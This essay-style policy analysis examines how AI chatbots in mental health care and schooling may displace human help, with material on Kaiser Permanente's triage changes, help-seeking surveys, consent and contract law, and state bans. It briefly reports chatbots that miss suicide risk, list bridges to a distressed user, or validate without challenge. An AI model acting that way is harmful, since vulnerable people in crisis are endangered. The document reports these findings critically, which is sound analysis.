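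In Eisenberg's interview *Allison Pugh on the Bonds That Sustain Us*, Pugh describes three possible futures, none of which she likes. Machines might handle easy cases and pass the hard ones to people. Poor people might get AI while rich people get human help. Or machines might do the intellectual work and leave the emotional work to people. She had visited a Silicon Valley school where some adults taught brief lessons and others met pupils individually to support them. She could imagine a poorer school saving money by keeping only the second group. The pupil whose school cannot find a mathematics teacher might then have an adult to support him but no adult who can teach him fractions.

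Interviews and observation are good evidence of how people justify automation and how it affects their work, but they cannot show how many jobs AI has eliminated or whether the poor have lost more human help than the rich.

### Nine triage clinicians, then three

A dispute at Kaiser Permanente, an American non-profit that both insures and treats its members, partially tests what Pugh expects employers to do. NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026) describes changes to Kaiser's mental health triage in Northern California. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a licensed clinical social worker, used to spend 10 to 15 minutes screening each patient. She says that since May 2025, unlicensed operators have screened patients using a script, or patients have used an online "e-visit". Her colleague Harimandir Khalsa says the triage team at Kaiser's Walnut Creek centre has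 gone from nine clinicians to three.

Romeo (2026) reports in *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* that Khalsa now takes almost two dozen triage calls a day, up to a third of them from patients who have struggled to get suitable care. Some tell her they have been sent all over the place. According to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026), the therapists' union has complained to state regulators that an algorithm recommends care without clinician oversight.

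Kaiser denies that AI replaces clinical expertise. It told NPR in spring 2026 that it was evaluating tools from the British company Limbic but was not using them. In KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health* (2026), Kaiser calls the e-visit an additional path to care and says every screen shows a phone number for reaching a live person. BenefitsPRO's *23k Kaiser nurses join therapists on strike over mental health AI concerns* (2026) reports Kaiser's statement that it has significantly increased its number of mental health clinicians over the past five years.

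Both sides may be right about the numbers, since Kaiser could have hired therapists while cutting triage staff. It is less clear that AI caused the cuts, because cheaper staff with a script took over much of the work. But this is close to the process Pugh describes, since an employer that has turned a clinician's judgment into a script loses less by giving the script to a machine. Patients did not cause the change by accepting AI, as nothing in the reporting suggests they asked for it.

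The workers and the company were also negotiating a contract at the time, so each had reasons to present the change in its own way. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that she had not yet seen AI replace any jobs in mental health care. The charity closed its eating disorders helpline as it introduced the chatbot Tessa, but gave other reasons for the closure.

### When AI brings people to human therapists

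Accepting AI can also lead people to human help. For example, Habicht and colleagues studied a chatbot that patients use to refer themselves to a therapist in English talking therapy services. The Loh Down on Science's *Bot Therapy*, a short radio feature on the study, reports that referrals rose by 15 per cent overall, by 29 per cent among ethnic minorities and by 179 per cent among nonbinary people, though the last increase was probably from a small base. It attributes the rise to the chatbot's anonymity, which apparently made some people more comfortable asking for a therapist than they would have been with a person.

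More referrals help patients only if staff have time to see them. If a service received 15 per cent more patients with no more staff time, everyone would wait longer. Those longer waits would be easier to justify than the harm from cutting staff, because the new patients have as good a claim to treatment as the existing ones. The chatbot may also save some of the staff time needed. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, the researchers' own account on Springer Nature Research Communities, says that clinicians receive a patient's questionnaire answers with the referral.

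Wright likewise sees paperwork as a clear use for AI, because paperwork takes therapists away from patients. Whether patients get that time back depends on the employer. If software saves each of ten therapists an hour a day, a clinic can offer ten more hours of treatment a day or employ one fewer therapist.

There is little evidence so far that AI will take the simple cases and let people in greater need see a therapist sooner. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told NPR that he saw little clinical use of AI so far, though he expected therapists and chatbots to work together in future. Kaiser says its e-visit connects members to care more quickly, but Khalsa describes patients who reach her late and frustrated. Settling that disagreement would require comparing waiting times before and after the change for equally ill patients.

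### Do people who use AI see professionals less?

For *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 from a commercial online panel in October 2025. Of these, 511 used AI for their mental health at least once a week and had at some point seen a mental health professional. They asked these 511 whether they had seen professionals more or less often since they started using AI.

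| Group | Less often | The same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| Currently seeing a professional (172) | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Saw one only in the past (339) | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users (83) | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |

Overall, twice as many people reported seeing professionals less often as reported seeing them more often. But 118 of the 145 who reported a fall were no longer in treatment. A woman who recovered and finished therapy would truthfully answer "less often" even if AI had nothing to do with it. Looking only at people still in treatment would leave out anyone who stopped going because of AI. Heavy users may see professionals less because they use AI so much, or they may use AI so much because they lost their therapist. All the answers also rely on memory.

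The West Health survey used a better question. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information* counts only visits that people would otherwise have made but skipped because of what AI told them, and 14 per cent of recent users had skipped one. Still, skipped visits can be good or bad for others. Someone who learns that a rash is harmless frees an appointment for another patient, while someone with a tumour who stays at home will need more care later.

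Young adults are the most likely to ask AI about their mental health without following up with a professional. In the KFF poll, 16 per cent of adults under 30 had done this, more than twice the share among people aged 50 and over. But young users were also the most likely to lack a provider or an appointment, so many may have had nobody to follow up with. *AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions*, a small survey of Saudi women, found that those who used AI more were less inclined to seek professional help. This may be because people who dislike therapists turn to AI, as the paper's discussion acknowledges.

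AI can affect human care even when people keep their therapists. In a sample of the general public, Bernaerts and colleagues found that 42.2 per cent of people who used chatbots for mental health support were in psychological treatment. Of these, 64 per cent had not told their therapist about the conversations. Their therapists may not know what other advice they are following.

These surveys also give little support so far to the prediction that poor people will be left with AI instead of human help. Ueda and colleagues found no consistent difference in AI use between income groups. The share who saw professionals less was 25 per cent among people with household incomes below $40,000, 22 per cent among those with $125,000 or more, and highest in between. Black respondents did have about twice the odds of using AI for mental health that white respondents had. But the question about seeing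 professionals went only to people who had already seen one, so it left out anyone too poor ever to have had a therapist. Those people would lose human help if a clinic never hired a therapist for them to see, which the question doesn't measure.

### The shortage is older than the chatbots

Defenders of AI services can reply that human help was already scarce. Kaiser also supports their case. In 2023 it agreed to pay $50 million, the largest penalty California's managed care regulator had ever imposed, for failings that included untimely care and too few mental health providers, according to KFF Health News. Its therapists in Northern California had struck for ten weeks in 2022. If Kaiser stopped using algorithms, its patients might get their triage clinicians back, but the shortage that led to the penalty would remain. Withholding a chatbot from the woman on the six-month waiting list would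 not increase the number of therapists either.

This is a good answer to anyone who blames AI for the existing queue, but it does not show that accepting AI will leave next year's queue unchanged. In the example of the 100 patients, the cuts would make everyone worse off even if human help was already scarce before the chatbot arrived.

Accepting AI might also reduce the pressure to hire. A San Francisco supervisor called a public hearing on Kaiser in July 2026 after constituents, including Kaiser employees, complained. The city and other public employers had paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums the year before, so the complaints carried weight. If a chatbot makes waiting bearable, fewer patients may complain, and politicians may hold fewer hearings. Similarly, if parents accept an AI tutor this year, a school may stop advertising its mathematics post, and next year's parents may not know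 that the post existed. Nobody has measured either effect in these cases, but people who use AI for personal matters tend to become more willing to choose it, which makes both effects more plausible.

### Human care first

Some critics would avoid the risk by requiring societies to provide human care before they allow AI to supplement it. *Companions Made of Code* (2025) examines eight chatbots and finds that they often fail to recognise signs of suicide risk. It argues that societies must guarantee equitable access to mental health services, make someone accountable for digital systems, and keep AI companions optional before anyone can meaningfully ask whether emotional AI belongs in mental health care.

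A government could start on accountability and optional use fairly soon, but equitable access is much harder. Even Kaiser, which has a legal duty to provide timely care and made $9.3 billion in net income in 2025, is still in dispute over access. It says it has spent more than $2 billion since 2020 on expanding mental health care and now consistently meets the state's standards, but its therapists dispute that patients get adequate care. A poor country with few psychiatrists would need far longer. Until then, the strict condition would deny the woman on the waiting list a chatbot she finds useful, and nobody else would gain unless denying it made the government hire faster.

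Under a weaker, more practical condition, a deployer that owes people human help could introduce AI as long as it did not reduce that help because people accepted the AI. In the example, this removes the loss of 0.1, so each of the 100 patients gains 2. The clinic would have to keep the therapists it has, which is possible now, rather than find therapists who don't yet exist.

A promise to maintain the total number of clinicians would not have protected the triage team at Walnut Creek if Kaiser was hiring elsewhere. A promise to keep every post would stop a clinic from moving staff from paperwork to treatment. A better promise would be that patients with a given need will not wait longer to see a qualified person, with the waiting times published. This promise would also cover a clinic that dismisses nobody but doesn't replace people who leave.

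A patient cannot secure a promise that AI won't replace therapists by accepting or refusing a chatbot on her own, so people have to bargain for it collectively. The therapists' union asked Kaiser for this promise and says that Kaiser resisted. *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI* (Gokhale, 2026) reports that the city's supervisors then adopted a nonbinding resolution urging Kaiser to limit its use of AI in mental health services. Kaiser has accepted a different kind of limit elsewhere. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* (2026) describes a 2025 agreement that gives unions representing 62,000 other health workers a say at every stage of decisions about AI.

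Unions represent workers, whose interests only partly overlap with patients'. A union might defend a job even if patients would gain more from spending the money on something else. Dutta Roy argues that users should help shape AI products. That seemed too demanding for ordinary consumer apps, but it is more persuasive when a clinic's decision affects all its patients. The clinic could ask them to choose between no change, a chatbot with the same staff, and a chatbot with fewer staff. In the example, all 100 patients would reject the chatbot with fewer staff, although each would have accepted the chatbot if asked individually.

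## What does the law require when people have no real alternative, and would a ban help them?

No general rule requires a clinic to ask its patients such a question before it buys a chatbot. The clinic's duties to them depend on where they live and on whether their complaint is about their data, their contract or the service itself.

### Consent to the use of data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law since 2018, comes close to making voluntariness a legal test. If an organisation relies on consent to use someone's personal data, that consent must be "freely given". According to the regulation's preamble, consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse or withdraw without detriment. Consent is also unlikely to be free when the balance of power is clearly unequal, particularly if the organisation is a public authority. If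 a company makes a service conditional on data uses that the service does not need, that counts heavily against the company.

In 2018 a school in Skellefteå, Sweden, tried out facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils whose guardians had agreed. The next year the Swedish data protection authority fined the municipality 200,000 kronor and held that the consent was invalid because pupils depend on their school. Parents' consent to an AI tutor would probably be invalid for the same reason, so the school would need another legal basis for recording pupils' answers, such as its public task of teaching. Similarly, a public health service can seldom rely on the consent of the woman on its waiting list, but it can lawfully process her messages under the provisions on health care.

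Private companies have more room to rely on consent. In July 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a dispute between Facebook's owner, Meta, and the German competition authority, which had objected to Meta's combining users' data from other websites and apps with their Facebook accounts (case C-252/21). The Court held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but its dominance counts against it and it must prove that the consent was free. Users must be able to keep using the service while refusing data uses it does not need. Meta therefore had to offer them an equivalent alternative without that processing, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

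Meta responded by offering Europeans a choice between a monthly subscription and personalised advertising. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that large platforms usually will not obtain valid consent if they offer only those two options, and urged them to consider a free version with less intrusive advertising. A year later the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under a separate law that covers the largest platforms. Meta then agreed to offer a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026.

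The ruling implies that a chatbot company should not require users to let it sell their disclosures or train on them as a condition of access. The company also cannot easily defend such terms by pointing to a competitor, because the Board's 2020 guidelines reject the argument that users are free to refuse when another company offers an equivalent service. That is stricter than the view that competition makes terms just. Paying a fee instead is a poor alternative for someone who uses a chatbot because she cannot afford a therapist, and the Board's opinion on fees concerned only large platforms.

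The alternative the Meta ruling requires is also the same service without the extra data use. A company can satisfy the ruling by giving the woman on the waiting list a chatbot that keeps only the data it needs, but she will still have to choose between a chatbot and six months without help.

### A right to reach a person

Another GDPR rule is relevant to the patient who can reach his clinic only through automated triage. Software may not by itself make decisions that significantly affect people unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Official guidelines count effects on access to health services as significant. Even when an exception applies, there must be safeguards, and under the contract and consent exceptions these include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. When the decision uses health data, the clinic needs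 explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Suppose a clinic's system alone decides how soon a doctor will see a patient. If no law authorises this, the clinic needs the patient's explicit consent. He can consent freely only if he can refuse and still see a doctor, so the clinic must keep another way to reach one. The clinic can avoid needing consent by having a nurse properly review every result, but the patient may still never speak to her. The law entitles him to human involvement in the decision, but not to have a person answer the telephone.

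Borrowers now have a clearer right to ask for a human than patients do. Under an EU directive that began to apply in June 2026, consumers can do so if they deal with a chatbot before signing an online contract for a loan or other financial service. Britain loosened its version of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions in 2025, though it kept restrictions on decisions that use health data. In November of that year, the European Commission proposed loosening the EU rule too.

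American protections are narrower and mostly concern insurers. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), a law firm's survey of new statutes, reports that Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota passed laws in 2026 barring insurers from using AI alone to refuse coverage. An insurer that made members use an app for eight weeks before paying for therapy would not obviously break these laws, since people rather than AI could have written that policy. Colorado also narrowed its general law on automated decisions in May 2026 and exempted most of what health care providers do.

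California protects employees in a similar way. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 30 September 2026 forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss staff. The law therefore gives a triage nurse some protection against being dismissed by an algorithm, but it does not protect her if a manager decides to replace her with one.

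### Economic duress

Contract law, by contrast, lets someone out of a deal she has already made. American courts generally recognise economic duress if the other party's wrongful threat or other wrongful act left her no reasonable alternative to agreeing. She may then cancel the contract or keep it, which suits someone who wants a service on better terms.

Bad circumstances alone are not enough to undo an agreement. *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026) discusses a lawsuit against the Metropolitan Museum of Art over a Picasso painting that a Jewish couple had sold in 1938 to pay for their escape from Nazi persecution. A federal court accepted that the couple had been under terrible pressure, but held in 2018 that this did not undo the sale, because the buyers had not caused the pressure. Kiener and Patterson support the principle with Wertheimer's point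 that people in dire circumstances, such as cancer patients, need the power to authorise what will help them.

On this approach, the woman's contract with an unconnected chatbot company stands. An agreement with an insurer that owes her therapy would be easier to challenge. In *Totem Marine v. Alyeska* (1978), a pipeline company withheld payment from a tugboat firm that it knew was close to bankruptcy, and the firm settled for a fraction of its claim. Alaska's Supreme Court held that this could amount to duress, since the company had helped to cause the financial distress it exploited. A court could apply the same reasoning to an insurer that withheld therapy until a desperate member signed a form agreeing that an app met the insurer's whole obligation.

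She might still lose, because courts often treat a lawsuit as a reasonable alternative even when it would be difficult or expensive. They could ask why she didn't sue the insurer instead of signing. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), New York's highest court accepted that a manufacturer facing a government deadline could not wait for the courts. Someone who is suicidal has at least as good a reason not to wait, though the cases Kiener and Patterson collect are mostly commercial.

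Kiener and Patterson also think it is a mistake to require that the weaker party had no reasonable alternative. In their example, a supplier learns that a factory urgently needs a part and demands five times the usual price. Paying would hurt the factory about as much as missing its deadline, so refusing would be reasonable, yet the supplier has plainly abused its position. They propose that courts ask whether the stronger party got the agreement in a way that disqualifies that party from relying on it. Their test would cover a company that raised the price of its app when a user sounded desperate, even if she could have done without the app. Current doctrine probably would not, because the company made no threat and owed her nothing.

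### Terms a court will not enforce

The doctrine of unconscionability fills part of this gap. The leading American case concerned Ora Lee Williams, who was supporting seven children on $218 a month when she bought a stereo on credit in 1962. Under the store's contracts, she still owed money on every item she had bought there since 1957 until she had paid for all of them. When she missed payments, the store tried to take everything back. A federal appeals court held in 1965 that courts may refuse to enforce a contract if one party had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other. It sent the case back for a trial judge to decide whether this applied to Williams's contracts.

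Most courts find a contract unconscionable only if one side had little real choice and the terms were also unfair. The woman on the waiting list has little choice, but a contract for a chatbot at an ordinary price on ordinary terms is not unconscionable. If the terms were unfair too, a court could strike out the offending clause and leave the rest. This matches the philosophical view that a company can be wrong to offer certain terms even though nobody should take the service away.

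Courts are most likely to reject the clause that makes people use the service at their own risk. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a patient had signed a release from liability for negligence to enter a charitable hospital. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the release because the hospital provided an essential service and patients were in no position to bargain. The court separated his consent to treatment, which nobody doubted, from his agreement to bear the consequences of the hospital's mistakes. Olsaretti's account of responsibility would make the same distinction. A chatbot company would reply that it is not a hospital, and a court would have to decide whether that is still true when many people use its product as one.

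Courts that protect desperate people can also leave them without help. In an essay for AIER, an American free-market research institute, Munger discusses *Post v. Jones* (1856), a case about a whaling ship, the *Richmond*, that ran aground in a remote sea. The captains of nearby ships bought its oil very cheaply, and the US Supreme Court set the sale aside because there had been no market and no competition. Munger points out that a captain who expects a court to do this will not risk his own ship for a small reward. Insurers solved the problem by agreeing in advance on what rescuers would earn. Captains who signed up didn't know whether they would be rescuing or rescued, so they had reason to want a price that was fair to both.

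### The states that ban AI therapy

According to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026), seven American states now have laws against AI therapy, though some of these laws are closer to bans than others.

| State | In force | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 2025 | Bans the use of AI to treat mental health |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Reserves therapy for licensed professionals and limits their use of AI to support tasks |
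| Vermont | June 2026 | Requires a professional to review and approve any mental health service; exempts supervised research |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Forbids AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional |
| Maine | July 2026 | Similar to Illinois; treats unlicensed AI therapy as an unfair trade practice |
| Colorado | August 2026 | Similar to Illinois |
| Rhode Island | January 2027 | Reserves therapy for licensed professionals and forbids them to leave treatment decisions to AI |

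The dates for 2026 and 2027 come from *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), although Manatt Health gives June 2026 as the start date for Rhode Island's rules for therapists.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines consent strictly. A client's agreement must be informed, voluntary, specific, written and open to withdrawal, and accepting general terms of use does not count. But this consent matters only when a licensed therapist wants to use AI to help with a session she records or transcribes. A company may not offer AI therapy to the public even with a client's consent, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

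The therapist may let AI schedule appointments, prepare notes and find referrals. She may not let it talk with clients therapeutically or detect their emotions or mental states. In the story about the $10 chatbot, Jane's therapist would therefore be breaking Illinois law by prescribing it. Read literally, the rule on detecting mental states would also stop a therapist from using software that picks out clients who sound suicidal.

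The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, so it may not cover a general chatbot that never calls itself a therapist. Newsday reports that many of the state laws don't cover products such as ChatGPT that are not explicitly marketed for therapy. The woman on the waiting list would then lose access to a chatbot built for therapy but could still use a general one.

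California's legislature passed a similar bill in August 2026 with only one vote against it in either house, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. In 2025 he had vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots because he feared it might unintentionally ban minors from using them at all, Newsday reported.

### What a ban would take away

In his essay, Munger illustrates the case against prohibition with a poor peasant who wants to sell his cornea to save his daughter. Someone announces that he has come to help by having soldiers stop the sale. The peasant should never have had to consider selling it, but now he cannot save his daughter.

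In the figures used throughout, the woman on the waiting list values a therapist at 10, the chatbot at 5 and waiting without either at 3. A ban would take away the chatbot and leave her waiting, without getting her a therapist. It would also override her judgment, though she knows most about her nights, because of a shortage she didn't cause. This reasoning led Faraci to hold that other people may have to not interfere with a wrongful deal.

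The argument is valid if her figures are about right, the ban leaves her other options unchanged, and her choice makes nobody else worse off. Supporters of bans can dispute each of these conditions.

The first is doubtful because the quality that makes a chatbot pleasant can also make it harmful. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the Daily Herald that therapists validate people but also challenge unhealthy thoughts. A user who gets only the validation may rate the service highly. The same article describes a 2025 Stanford study in which several chatbots responded to a message about a lost job and tall bridges in New York by listing bridges. Newer models probably handle that message better, but it is an easy case to test. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, is more concerned with harm that builds up over months of conversations, none of which seems significant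 on its own. He adds that labels telling people they are talking to an AI may deepen their trust, so a warning could make matters worse.

Whether a chatbot's harms justify a ban depends on how severe they are as well as how common. Suppose the chatbot is worth 5 to most users but −60 to those it seriously harms, and a ban would leave everyone at 3. Under a ban, each harmed user would gain 63 and everyone else would lose 2, so the ban would do more good than harm overall only if the chatbot seriously harms more than about 3 per cent of its users. At that rate, a trial with 106 users, as in the Therabot study, would very probably include at least one such case. But staff monitored the Therabot trial, and most trials leave out the people at highest risk, among whom the rate could be much higher. The calculation therefore supports keeping a product away from people in crisis more than it supports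 banning it for everyone, although a company can't always tell who is in crisis.

Supporters could also argue that a ban would improve the woman's other options, because a government that cannot offer a chatbot will have to hire therapists. If the ban cut her wait to a month, and she valued that at 7, she would be better off than with the chatbot. But the Illinois act does not fund therapists, limit waiting times or require anyone to hire. The only pressure to hire comes from patients who suffer more and complain more, so the ban would use this year's patients, without asking them, to improve the service for next year's.

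Her choice can make others worse off if a clinic cuts staff as patients accept the chatbot. In the example of the hundred patients, a ban keeps each of them from ending up 7.9 worse off. But a rule against cutting staff because of the chatbot would leave each of them 2 better off, so the ban is the better policy only if nobody can enforce that rule. Staff also have an interest in a ban. National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) lists protecting the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers among the law's aims. An analysis by the California Legislature names three associations of therapists and other providers among the sponsors of the vetoed bill, along with the National Union of Healthcare Workers, which represents Kaiser's therapists in Northern California. Therapists know what bad therapy does to people, and they also compete with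 the product. The bill's author acknowledged the shortage of providers, and a press release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, puts nearly a third of Californians in areas with too few.

### What people do when a service disappears

There seems to be no survey yet of what people in Illinois or Nevada did after the bans. Newsday found that some apps blocked users in states with bans, while others changed nothing and waited for the law to become clearer, so any effect on users would be hard to measure.

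The best evidence is the survey of British users who lost the app Ash. About half then relied mainly on general-purpose AI or sought no support, while about one in eight relied mainly on a private therapist or the NHS. Few of the users contacted replied, and nobody measured whether the people who moved to ChatGPT did better or worse. Still, the sample would have to be very unrepresentative if many users had moved to human therapists.

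Italy offers a rough comparison. Its data protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools to bypass the block increased. Patients might find a block harder to evade, since programmers are better at this than most people. The programmers also had no need to confide in anyone, as patients may.

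Withdrawing a service can itself hurt the people who use it. When the maker of the companion app Replika removed erotic role play in 2023, some users felt that their companion had become somebody else, and De Freitas and colleagues linked this feeling to mourning. A regulator that wants to end a service people already rely on therefore has reason to make the provider give users notice, a copy of their history and a referral.

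### Remedies short of a ban

The philosophical objections mostly concern problems such as the lack of a way to refuse, the terms offered, or a duty that someone has not met. A ban instead treats the AI service itself as the problem. The remedies differ in which of these problems they address.

| Remedy | Defect it can repair | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards | Careless harm, and risks that users cannot judge | The queue and the lack of choice |
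| Fair terms | Exploitation | Any duty to provide human help |
| Guaranteed route to a human | Involuntariness, and coercion by a gatekeeper | A shortage of humans at the end of the route |
| Time-limited deployment tied to staffing | Unmet duty, and harm to other patients | Bad terms and unsafe products |
| Asking users what they would choose with a better human option | Mistaken claims about what users want | Everything else, unless somebody acts on the answer |

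Legislatures most often set minimum standards. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Utah allows therapy chatbots if they disclose what they are. Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health* describes a law under which a company can defend itself in court by showing, among other things, that a licensed therapist helped develop the product and that the product puts users' safety above engagement. Manatt Health counts eight chatbot laws passed in the first half of 2026, six of which require systems to detect signs of a mental health crisis and respond appropriately. California now requires independent audits of companion chatbots that children use, and lets an injured child sue. In October, New York went further by restricting how companion chatbots behave towards children, as Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026)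 describes. These restrictions are narrower than a ban on the chatbots themselves.

These rules let the woman keep her chatbot and make it less likely to harm her. Their effect depends on whether anyone checks compliance and on where she lives. Lopopolo (2026), in *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI*, finds that a product can be legal in one state and expose its maker to criminal charges in another. Aldhalimi (2026) argues for a federal framework that sets requirements according to risk, but Congress has not enacted one.

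Rules on terms would go further against exploitation than standards can, since a safe chatbot can still be a bad bargain. A regulator could forbid higher prices for distressed users, advertising based on what they confide, and clauses that make them bear the cost of the company's negligence. The example of the whaling insurers suggests settling such terms before anybody is desperate. A health insurer could agree on them with its members at enrolment, when few of them know whether they will need the service. A company might leave if the terms cost it more than it earns. In the earlier example, the company gains 20 from a user, so it could give up the subscription worth 8 and still have good reason to stay.

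A guaranteed route to a human helps the triage patient most. If he can telephone a receptionist instead, his use of the system begins to indicate consent, and the clinic can no longer use his need for a doctor to make him hand over data. The guarantee needs a time limit, because a line that nobody answers for two hours is hardly an alternative. It does little for the woman, because the therapist she would be sent to has no appointments.

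For her, the more useful remedy is temporary permission. A health service might offer the chatbot for a year and, to renew, have to show that waits for a therapist had not grown and that it had tried to fill its vacant posts. Existing schemes have time limits but no staffing condition. Utah has agreements that relax its rules for particular companies, including a psychiatry company that uses AI, and Idaho and Iowa considered two-year provisional licences for AI clinical services, tied to safety tests. If a service failed a staffing test, withdrawing the chatbot would punish its patients, so it would be better to make the service pay for treatment elsewhere. Another option is to regulate insurers. From January 2027, Colorado forbids them to reimburse psychotherapy that an AI system performs, which makes it harder for an insurer to count a chatbot as the therapy it owes.

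Asking users is the cheapest remedy, but it fixes the least on its own. A clinic that surveys only its chatbot's users will learn that they prefer the chatbot to waiting. If it also asks what they would choose if a therapist were free next month, it can learn which users would leave and which would stay. Their answers would be more reliable if the clinic made the offer real for a few users chosen at random. A school could do the same by asking parents to choose between the AI tutor and a teacher shared with a neighbouring school, then hiring the teacher if enough parents wanted one.
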